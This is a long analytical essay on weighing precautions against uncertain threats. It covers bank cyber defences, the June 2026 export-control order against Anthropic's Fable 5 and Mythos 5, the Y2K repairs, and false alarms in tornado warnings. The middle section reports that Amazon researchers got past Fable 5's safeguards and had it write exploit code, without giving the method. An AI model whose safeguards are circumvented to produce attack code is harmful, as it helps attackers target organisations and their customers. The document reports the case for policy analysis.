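| Better backups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% |
| Faster patching | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 | 8% |
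| Whole package | 2.0 | 1.5 | 20 | 2.5% |

Access control and backups are no-regret measures, but faster patching is not. A bank that puts its risk at 5% would do better to buy only the first two, even though the expected benefits of the whole package easily exceed its cost. If hurried updates also add a 5% annual chance of a $10 million outage, the break-even probability for faster patching rises to 13%.

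### The five actions

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) indicates roughly how much harm the five actions would prevent even without any new AI threat. It covers more than 22,000 breaches from late 2024 to late 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed. In the financial sector, attackers got in through software flaws in 22% of breaches, by phishing in 20% and with stolen or misused credentials in 15%. Attackers therefore already exploit the weaknesses that the agencies want banks to fix.

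The verdicts below are judgements, since neither Verizon nor the agencies priced the measures.

| Action | Cost if no AI attack comes | Savings anyway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the attack surface | Staff time to find out who uses each system, and lost access if they get it wrong | Maintenance and ordinary intrusions | No-regret for systems nobody uses, low-regret for most others |
| Install updates faster | Testing, overtime and the occasional update that breaks a service | Intrusions through known flaws | Low-regret for exposed systems with flaws attackers already use, costly if applied to everything |
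| Deal with legacy systems | A new system, the move to it and retraining | Repairs and special support | Replacement is costly, isolation usually low-regret |
| Control access | Extra logins, reviews and locked-out staff | Attacks with stolen passwords, and some insider fraud | No-regret for critical systems |
| Prepare for incidents | Days of staff time | Ransomware, hardware failures and bad updates | No-regret, unless a test has to interrupt services |

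Faster patching is the hardest measure to classify because the disruption it can cause depends so much on the system. A failed update to a laptop inconveniences one person, but a failed update to a payment system can stop the bank. The agencies are particularly worried about operational systems with long update cycles, but a rushed update often does the most damage there. The bank can first cut these systems' outside connections, then test the update at its usual pace.

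Replacing a legacy system would rarely pass the strict test, but the bank should count only the added cost of replacing it early. If the bank would have replaced a $10 million system in two years anyway, replacing it now costs about $1 million in interest at 5% a year, plus any extra cost of rushing the work. The warning may justify that expense, though it probably would not justify spending $10 million.

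### How specific the warning is

The case for the targeted package depends on the assumption that an attack has an 80% chance of taking the expected form. If the warning is vaguer and the chance is only 50%, the package averts 45% of the $40 million loss, or $18 million, instead of $28.8 million. The general package averts $20 million and has a lower net cost, so the targeted package is then the worse choice however likely an attack is.

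Even minimax regret, which favoured the targeted package when the bank used its average cost in an attack, now favours the general one. With the general package, the bank's largest regret is the $0.5 million wasted if no attack comes. With the targeted package, it is $4.5 million, because an attack would cost the bank $25 million on average, compared with $20.5 million under the general package.

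| Chance that an attack takes the expected form | Targeted package is the better buy above |
|---|---|
| 50% | Never |
| 70% | 48.1% |
| 80% | 28.4% |
| 90% | 20.2% |
| 100% | 15.6% |

The targeted package is the better choice only if the bank knows exactly what form an attack would take and the chance of an attack is at least near the top of the 2–19% range from past warnings. If the bank doesn't know the form, a higher probability of attack doesn't strengthen the case for the targeted package. So a bank choosing between general and targeted protection should press the source about how the attack would work before asking how likely it is.

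The June statement describes no particular attack, which is a good reason to answer it with general protection. The alerts before WannaCry, by contrast, named a flaw that a single patch could fix on most machines. Such detail makes a countermeasure more likely to work and usually cheaper. But a detailed forecast of criminals' behaviour, unlike a description of a software flaw, can go out of date because criminals can change their method when they see banks defending against it.

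There is some evidence that AI-enabled attacks have mostly taken familiar forms. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. The median technique had 55 earlier examples. Defences against ordinary malware should therefore stop much AI-assisted malware too, if they work fast enough. But the figures cover attacks that used 2025 models, and stronger models may make rarer techniques more practical.

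### Why basic measures remain undone

If most of these measures nearly pay for themselves, it is odd that organisations don't take them. Attackers already use the flaws in CISA's catalogue, yet in 2025 the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Uncertainty about the threat therefore can't explain much of the delay.

Organisations kept fixing flaws, but the number they had to fix grew faster than the number they fixed. According to TechTarget, the median number of catalogued flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, the number fixed stayed roughly the same, as one would expect if staff were already fixing as many as they could. Security Point Break (2026) reports that across flaws of all kinds, organisations made about 30% more fixes than in the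 previous year, while the number of flaws to fix rose from 296 million to 527 million, counting each copy of a flaw on each machine separately. Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time".

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* makes a similar argument in economic terms. The number of reported flaws is growing quickly, but the capacity to fix them is not. If so, many banks underestimate how much time patching one flaw takes away from fixing others.

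Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for weak passwords, since changing one takes minutes. Verizon found that half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months to fix. A more likely reason for the delay is that a supplier's customers bear much of the loss from a break-in, so the supplier has less reason to hurry.

A warning shouldn't change the case for a no-regret measure, which was already worth taking, though it may help a head of security get the money. It can change the decision on a low-regret measure. The general package has a break-even probability of 2.5%, so a bank that had put its risk at 2% would not buy it, but a credible warning that doubled the estimate to 4% would justify the purchase.

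A warning can also do harm if it only adds to the list of urgent work. Staff who have time to fix four flaws cannot fix eight, even if a minister or an agency orders them to. CISA's June 2026 patching directive is more useful because it specifies which flaws agencies can fix later.

### The export-control order of 12 June

The US government's main targeted measure of 2026 restricted access to the AI models seen as the source of the threat. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both for everyone.

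Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials it had found a way past the new model's safeguards, and that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm.

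In its letter, the Commerce Department cited a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, noted that officials had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

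The public therefore had to rely on competing descriptions of evidence it could not see. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed inconsistent with the report. She argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI models.

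More evidence appeared on 30 June, when the government lifted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could easily check it because Anthropic named the models.

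#### What it cost

Users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Mythos 5's trusted partners lost access to that model for at least two weeks, until the government exempted some of them on 26 June. Anthropic's other models remained available. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include researchers needed to fix the problem.

The financial cost is much less clear. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government and said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). This is hard to believe, since the product had been on sale for three days. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could seriously harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), but the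 coverage gave no figure for losses from the June order. FutureSearch forecast that the order would barely change its central estimate of Anthropic's value, about $1.1 trillion, but would make the bad outcomes worse. It expected half to three-quarters of that extra downside to disappear once the order ended.

Other American companies may have lost sales too. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

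#### Whether it was justified

Supporters of the order can argue that officials faced a possible cyber weapon, had already asked for a voluntary withdrawal and chose a measure they could reverse. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gave a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence. The pressure may also have led Anthropic to train a new and better filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

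Many of the objections are legal. Mayer Brown said that using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated remote access to cloud software as outside export law. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the order amounted to compulsory approval of AI models, which the president's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

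The practical objection is stronger. Such an order prevents only the harm that attackers cannot do with another model. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have done almost all the harm from the reported technique with other models, so no probability of attack could have justified the order. If the bypass had unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 had, the order could have prevented a large share of the harm until a rival matched them. Officials could have learned a great deal by trying Amazon's prompts on a few other models, which should take hours rather than weeks.

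A brief suspension of Fable 5 while they did so would have been defensible. Including Mythos 5 in the order is harder to justify, because the bypass defeated safeguards on the public version, and Mythos 5's partners were trusted organisations that already had a version with fewer safeguards. The order also had no public condition for ending it, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell what Anthropic had to do.

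Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Applying the first criterion would have exposed the main weakness in the case for the order. But the companies are drafting a scale that would be used to judge their own products, so the government should test the scores itself.

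### Where general protection falls short

Some attacks bypass the systems that general protection covers. A criminal who imitates a manager's voice and persuades a clerk to send a payment doesn't need an unpatched server. In the simulated attacks that Verizon studied, people fell for voice and text messages at a median rate 40% higher than for email. A bank can respond with a targeted rule, such as calling back on a known number before any large payment, which costs little and works just as well whether or not the voice is AI-generated. Suppliers are another gap, because they were involved in 34% of the financial sector's breaches and a bank's own patching doesn't protect their servers.

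Other attacks harm people outside the bank, so the bank has little financial reason to prevent them. For example, criminals could use AI to impersonate the bank and steal its customers' savings without disrupting its systems.

The same problem is a reason for governments and developers to consider safeguards on the models themselves. A filter on a model protects every potential victim at once, including small organisations that will never patch quickly. Fable 5 launched with a filter that passed risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* explains. But such a filter protects people only until attackers can download a comparable model without one. For cyber tasks, comparable models have recently become available to download within a few months, which gives defenders time to patch a great deal.

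General protection by individual organisations is weakest against catastrophic misuse, such as someone using AI to start an epidemic. Backups that protect a hospital's records would not help its patients. Most measures that could prevent such an event are targeted, such as safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material. Broader preparations, such as disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity, also help against natural epidemics, but only governments can provide them on the necessary scale.

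A warning of losses on this scale is not always evidence that they are likely. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company preparing to sell shares has good legal reasons to list every serious risk, however remote, so this statement is little help in estimating the probability. Forecasts and laboratory trials are more useful for that.

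### Dividing a budget

The example so far assumes that the bank can afford only one package. If it can afford both, it should judge the targeted package by how much it reduces the loss that remains after the general one. That loss is $20 million, of which the targeted package averts $14.4 million, so the bank should buy both if the probability of an attack is above 20.8% and only the general package if it is lower. Buying only the targeted package is never the best choice. If the attack takes the expected form in only half of cases, the threshold for adding the targeted package rises to 33.3%.

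At a 10% risk, the bank could divide a budget of $5.2 million as follows:

- $2 million for the general package now;
- $0.3 million to design and test the targeted package, on the staged terms described earlier;
- $2.9 million in reserve, to install it if the trigger goes off.

This plan has an expected net benefit of about $1.9 million, compared with $1.5 million for the general package alone, as long as the trigger gives enough notice of 80% of attacks. If the trigger is much less reliable, the bank should drop the last two items.

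The bank should set aside money for threats that bypass general protection before it spends the rest. Otherwise, a security team can keep improving its patching for years while the payments desk still accepts instructions by telephone. A targeted measure should get this money only if the threat is specific enough for the measure to work and most of the loss would remain even with general protection.

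If the bank is shorter of staff time than of money, it should rank measures by how much each saves per hour of staff time. A measure that saves $200,000 and takes 500 hours saves $400 an hour, so it should come before one that saves $300,000 but takes 1,500 hours, which saves $200 an hour. Disconnecting an unused server will often rank above a much more impressive project.

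## The year 2000 problem and the value of preparation

The year 2000 problem, often called Y2K or the millennium bug, was a fault in computers that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming.

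### A fault that anyone could look for

Programmers began leaving the century out of dates in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was expensive and few expected their programs to last until 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a payroll program at Berlin's German Opera that, in 2000, treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Many personal computers and industrial controllers had similar faults in their clocks, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 would be a leap year.

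The harm was much harder to estimate. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell (1999) found no close historical analogy and no data from similar transitions. The number of faulty chips inside machinery was especially hard to estimate. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001%, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, had admitted in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

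Unlike a pandemic or a cyber attack, the year 2000 problem had a known date, and owners could inspect their systems for the fault and even rehearse. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and no one could enter or leave. A bank has no comparable way to test what criminals will do with next year's AI models.

The fixed date also had a drawback. Failures might all come at once, and everyone needed the same scarce programmers before the same deadline.

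### What the repairs cost

The committee collected estimates from the Commerce Department, the consultancies Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC), and a *Newsweek* journalist.

| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | Not given |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | Not given |
| IDC | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| *Newsweek* journalist | Not given | $500 billion |

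Estimates of spending on the year 2000 problem followed no common method. Many organisations assumed a cost of a dollar per line of code. Thomas gives a world total of $300–500 billion but calls it "not well evidenced". The only fairly firm figure is for the US federal government, which spent about $8.3 billion. The totals also include new equipment that organisations would eventually have bought anyway.

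### What went wrong

The committee counted hundreds of computer problems after 1 January 2000 but no serious disruption. A computer fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a police department in Mississippi sent hundreds of incorrect demands for traffic fines. The committee took many of these cases from news reports and could not verify them all. The record on nuclear power is especially unclear. The committee listed minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants, while Thomas cites a news story, since removed, on 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries.

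Some of the harm came from the repairs. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

The most serious failure Thomas describes began in January 2000, when a computer system used by nine British hospitals started miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

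### The case for fixing on failure

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most organisations should have chosen to "fix on failure", leaving a system alone and repairing it if it went wrong. He made an exception for critical systems that have to work continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation.

Quiggin argues, in part, that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Programs that look ahead were already handling dates in 2000, and Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so his best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

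That was too confident, because a count of zero is statistically compatible with an underlying average of up to about three failures, which would mean about six in 2000. The early failures also differed in kind. Brown and Campbell noted that errors before the date often affected forecasting and scheduling, while most faulty chips in machinery would fail at the turn of the year. The calm of 1999 was therefore good evidence about accounting software but weak evidence about power stations.

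Quiggin has better evidence in a survey quoted by the US government's own coordinating council. Before January 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Most companies could evidently fix systems after they failed.

The Down's syndrome tests show the limits of this approach. It works if somebody notices the failure quickly, can repair it quickly and can undo the harm, as when a cash register stops working. A medical program that keeps running but gives wrong answers does not meet all these conditions.

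A break-even calculation shows which equipment was worth checking. Suppose the example bank could check a device for $100. With a 2.5% chance of a fault, the check pays if a failure would cost more than $4,000. With a 0.001% chance, it pays only if a failure would cost more than $10 million. It was therefore reasonable to check a great deal of machinery in early 1999, but only the most critical devices by the end of the year. Unfortunately, organisations had already spent most of the money by the time the better figure was available.

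Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would gain little by being right and might face a lawsuit after any breakdown, while nobody would sue a company for doing too much. Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he has reason to defend the repairs, but he too describes waste. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to replace it.

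### Italy and other late starters

Quiggin's main evidence is that countries that made few preparations had little trouble. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Taskforce 2000, a private British group, advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Italy had some failures, including in the courts of Naples and Venice and in 20 small-town governments, but none worse than those in the United States.

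Italy had made some preparations, though. Thomas quotes IDC figures that put 1999 spending on the problem at $34 billion in the United States and $2.5 billion in Italy. That is $195 and $97 per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computers, so the gap shrinks from nearly fourteenfold to twofold. But these figures cover only 1999, and American organisations had started years earlier. If Italy spent nothing before 1999, IDC's total for the United States implies that Americans spent about eight times as much per line over the whole period.

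Spending is also a poor measure of how much work a country did. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under United Nations auspices, reported that the cost of repairs fell from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents later, because programmers developed automatic tools. Late starters could also use other people's test results and suppliers' corrected software.

Quiggin doubts this explanation. He argues that if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, a country could not have relied on work done abroad, and that if it could, Australia should have waited too. The first objection is weak, because once one company has tested a type of controller and found it harmless, other owners of the same type can often skip the test. The second is stronger, but not everyone can wait for someone else to go first. Waiting was also risky, since in early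 forecasts the cost rose to more than $4 a line of code by 1998 as programmers became scarce.

Small firms are a fair comparison for each other, but a poor one for a large bank running programs from the 1970s. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. That claim comes from people who had organised the repairs, but it is much more plausible for old financial software, which uses dates constantly, than for lifts or microwave ovens.

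Defenders of the spending also say that many failures went unreported. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. There is some evidence for under-reporting, as 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. But nobody could have hidden a national power cut, so the unreported failures were probably mostly small. Where organisations quietly repaired small failures, this supports Quiggin's case for fixing on failure. It does not support his case where errors stayed hidden while people came to harm, as in the British hospitals.

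### Judging prevention after the event

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation makes a threat look in hindsight as if it had never been serious. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's response, made this point in January 2000 when he attributed the quiet new year to the success of the repairs (USINFO, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). But the same argument could be used to defend any precaution, even a useless one, so an institution needs other evidence to justify one.

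#### Comparison groups

The best way to judge the value of preparation is to compare organisations that faced the same threat and differed only in how they prepared. Y2K provided a few small examples. Shops that used CyberCash's payment software could install a free update, and some of those that didn't install it charged customers twice. The update clearly mattered, although the double charges were easy to correct.

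Such groups usually differ in other ways too. Suppose that after a warning about attacks, 2% of banks that patch quickly suffer a breach, compared with 6% of those that patch slowly. Fast patching may have prevented two-thirds of the breaches, or the fast patchers may be better run. One check is to compare the two groups' losses from something patching cannot affect, such as forged cheques. If the fast patchers' losses are also two-thirds lower there, patching probably explains little of the difference in breaches.

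#### Faults found in testing

Y2K tests were unusually informative because engineers could see what an unrepaired system would have done. When a Swedish nuclear plant moved its clocks forward in 1998, the reactor's computers did not recognise the date, so they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

A count of faults can still understate or overstate the harm they would cause. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, found date functions in about 10% of them, and found faults in 4% of those. Only about three controllers were faulty, but Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor safely. In other equipment, a "failure" often meant only a wrong date in a report. Whoever records a fault should therefore also record what it would have done, how long a repair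 would have taken and whether anyone would have noticed.

#### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that almost caused serious harm, or that caused it in one place and not in another. At the end of 1996, an aluminium plant's control system could not handle the 366th day of a leap year and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand, saving millions of dollars. This fault was different from the year 2000 problem, but it showed that date faults could damage heavy machinery and that people could sometimes intervene.

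#### Predictions recorded beforehand

Forecasts are useful if they were written down before the event and predicted different results. The economist Edward Yardeni predicted a worldwide recession and was wrong. In November 1999, Brown and Campbell expected at most a passing effect on American growth. Koskinen told Congress the same month that the main national systems would make "a successful transition", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Quiggin had argued in a newspaper that September that the bug might never cause problems.

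Koskinen and Quiggin both expected calm in the United States, so the American result could not settle their dispute. Forecasts for countries that had prepared late were a better test. The travel warnings about Italy proved wrong, which counts in Quiggin's favour. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center had also predicted few serious disruptions worldwide, so this result also fits more than one explanation. A useful forecast would have given a failure rate for unrepaired systems of a given type, which could then have been checked by counting actual failures.

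Hardly anyone assessed afterwards whether the year 2000 preparations were worth the cost. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its 17-page official report did not compare costs and benefits. The US Senate's special committee judged the effort justified, but it had held 35 hearings to promote preparation, so it was partly judging its own work.

The existing evidence suggests that repairing critical systems was worthwhile, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment was not. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin wrote the essay *Y2K* 25 years after the event, and in the discussion below it he agreed that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He objected to the effort spent everywhere else, including at the public body on whose board he sat, which was officially advised to check even its microwave ovens.

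### The side benefits

Defenders of the spending add that it would have been useful even without the fault. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that most organisations had never had a complete list of their computer systems. Even the US Defense Department had not known how many critical systems it had. Many organisations replaced old equipment, documented their programs for the first time, and tested emergency plans.

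The repairs brought these benefits, but they also had drawbacks. Brown and Campbell thought the repairs took money and staff away from more productive investments. Companies and agencies also gave outside contractors access to sensitive systems, which created new security risks.

The price of new equipment overstates the cost of preparation if the old equipment would soon have been replaced anyway. Suppose half of the $100 billion that Americans spent went on replacements they would otherwise have bought two years later. At 5% interest a year, buying them early cost about $5 billion, so the whole effort cost about $55 billion. The effort passes the no-regret test only if its other benefits, such as the inventories and emergency plans, would have been worth $55 billion even if no computer had contained the fault, and nobody has shown that they would have been.

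Some people also credit year 2000 continuity plans with helping firms in New York keep working after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, because a plan for working without the usual computers is useful whatever caused the failure. But the year 2000 effort should get credit only for plans that firms would not have written anyway. According to Brown and Campbell, most of the cost of repairs went on searching for faults and testing the corrections. The plans may well have been a no-regret measure, but their usefulness in 2001 cannot justify the much larger cost of searching through old code.

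## False alarms and alarm fatigue

A source can be good at detecting a threat and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitoring service watches 1,000 banks for a year, and attackers hit 20 of them (2%). The service warns 90% of the banks that are about to be hit and 10% of the others. That makes 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 15.5% of its warnings are right. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low here because so few of the banks are attacked.

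Such a warning is still useful because it raises a bank's estimated risk from 2% to 15.5%, while a bank that receives no warning can lower its estimate to about 0.2%. For the example bank, 15.5% is far above the 2.5% probability at which the general package breaks even. A few false alarms are also a poor reason to ignore the service, since there is a 43% chance that five warnings in a row will all be wrong.

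The false alarm rate is the share of quiet cases in which the alarm goes off, which is 10% here. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, which is 84.5%. Most research on tornado warnings uses the ratio.

### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

Signal detection theory explains the tradeoff between false alarms and missed threats. A source warns when its evidence passes some threshold. Real threats tend to produce stronger evidence than quiet periods do, but the ranges overlap, so raising the threshold cuts false alarms and adds misses. Only evidence that better distinguishes threats from quiet periods can reduce both.

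The table shows the monitoring service at three thresholds, with the same skill at each. The figures are based on the assumptions that the strength of evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of case and that each false alarm costs $1,000.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Warnings that are right | Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | If $50,000 | If $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
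| Low | 245 | 0.6 | 7% | $251,000 | $274,000 | $540,000 |
| Middle | 98 | 2 | 15.5% | $118,000 | $198,000 | $1.1 million |
| High | 20 | 6.1 | 41% | $81,000 | $325,000 | $3.1 million |

Each of the three thresholds is the best choice for one of the three losses. Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold for doctors also applies to warnings: the service should warn whenever the probability of an attack is above c/(c + m), where c is the loss from a false alarm and m is the loss from a miss. The threshold is 9% when a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.2% when it is 500 times as harmful. A source that warns of disasters should therefore often be wrong, and a high false alarm ratio is not in itself a sign of incompetence.

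The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that US tornado forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing warnings, although their skill had not changed. They issued fewer false alarms, but they missed more storms and gave residents less time to take cover.

### Three costs of a false alarm

First, people waste time and effort responding to false alarms. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. About three in four tornado warnings are false, so most of that time was spent under false warnings. The figure overstates the waste if many people carried on as normal, but it explains why forecasters now draw warnings around the storm instead of covering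 whole counties. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that nurses in intensive care units spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

The response can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976. A bank that shuts down a payment system because of a false alarm causes the outage it was trying to prevent. Fear of this harm can weaken defences too. Before criminals stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, its staff had switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

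The third harm from false alarms is a weaker response to later warnings, known as the cry-wolf effect. It could change which threshold is best. Suppose the low threshold produces so many false alarms that staff act on only 80% of correct warnings, while at the middle threshold they act on 95%. They would then respond to about 15.5 of the 20 attacks at the low threshold and 17.1 at the middle one, so the low threshold would protect fewer banks. The evidence conflicts on whether people react this way.

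### Tornado warnings

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory and reported the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But people can be less afraid and still take precautions, so the experiments don't show that a false alarm makes anyone less likely to take shelter.

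Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. They also found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. Forecasters therefore had little to gain from moving the warning threshold in either direction.

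Simmons and Sutter's result is the most worrying in the literature, but the evidence is indirect. They had data on where people died, but not on whether those people had heard the warning or how they responded.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 residents of 17 places, conducted between 2008 and 2010 within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. Where the local false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 18% lower. But residents' ratings of how often false alarms occurred in their area predicted neither the actual ratio nor their own behaviour. Nearly two-thirds chose 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency.

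*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in a survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. About 87% of local warnings had been false, but respondents guessed 39% on average. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people there said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 1% higher for each percentage point in their estimate. This doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter, because people who take cover every time may remember more of the occasions when nothing happened.

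Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two surveys. Given the margins of error that Lim and colleagues report, a false alarm ratio 10 points higher could mean anything from about 6% lower odds of acting to 15% higher odds. That range excludes the 18% drop in the earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues. The earlier result is probably less reliable. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and everyone in the same place shared the same false alarm ratio, so the survey in effect compared 17 places that may have differed in other ways. But the later survey relied on people's memories of warnings that might have been months or years old, and it covered a region where nearly every county has a high ratio.

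Together, these studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect among the public is possible but too small to show up reliably. Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it. That goes too far if Simmons and Sutter are even roughly right about deaths, but it is a reasonable reply to officials who withhold a warning only because they fear the public will become complacent.

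### An experiment with road salt

A laboratory experiment, unlike a survey, can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide on 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer advised each student, using different thresholds for different groups. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for the 354 students in the analysis.

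| Computer advised salting when the chance of frost was at least | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Following the advice cost least at the 20% threshold, as the cost-loss rule predicts. The students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least. But when LeClerc compared the 20% and 30% thresholds, fewer false alarms brought no statistically significant improvement in students' decisions, their trust in the advice or how often they followed it.

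Telling students the probability of frost helped much more. It lowered the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,052 to $1,002 a night, and they followed the advice more closely. There were still false alarms, but the students could see why the computer had advised salting on a night when frost was unlikely.

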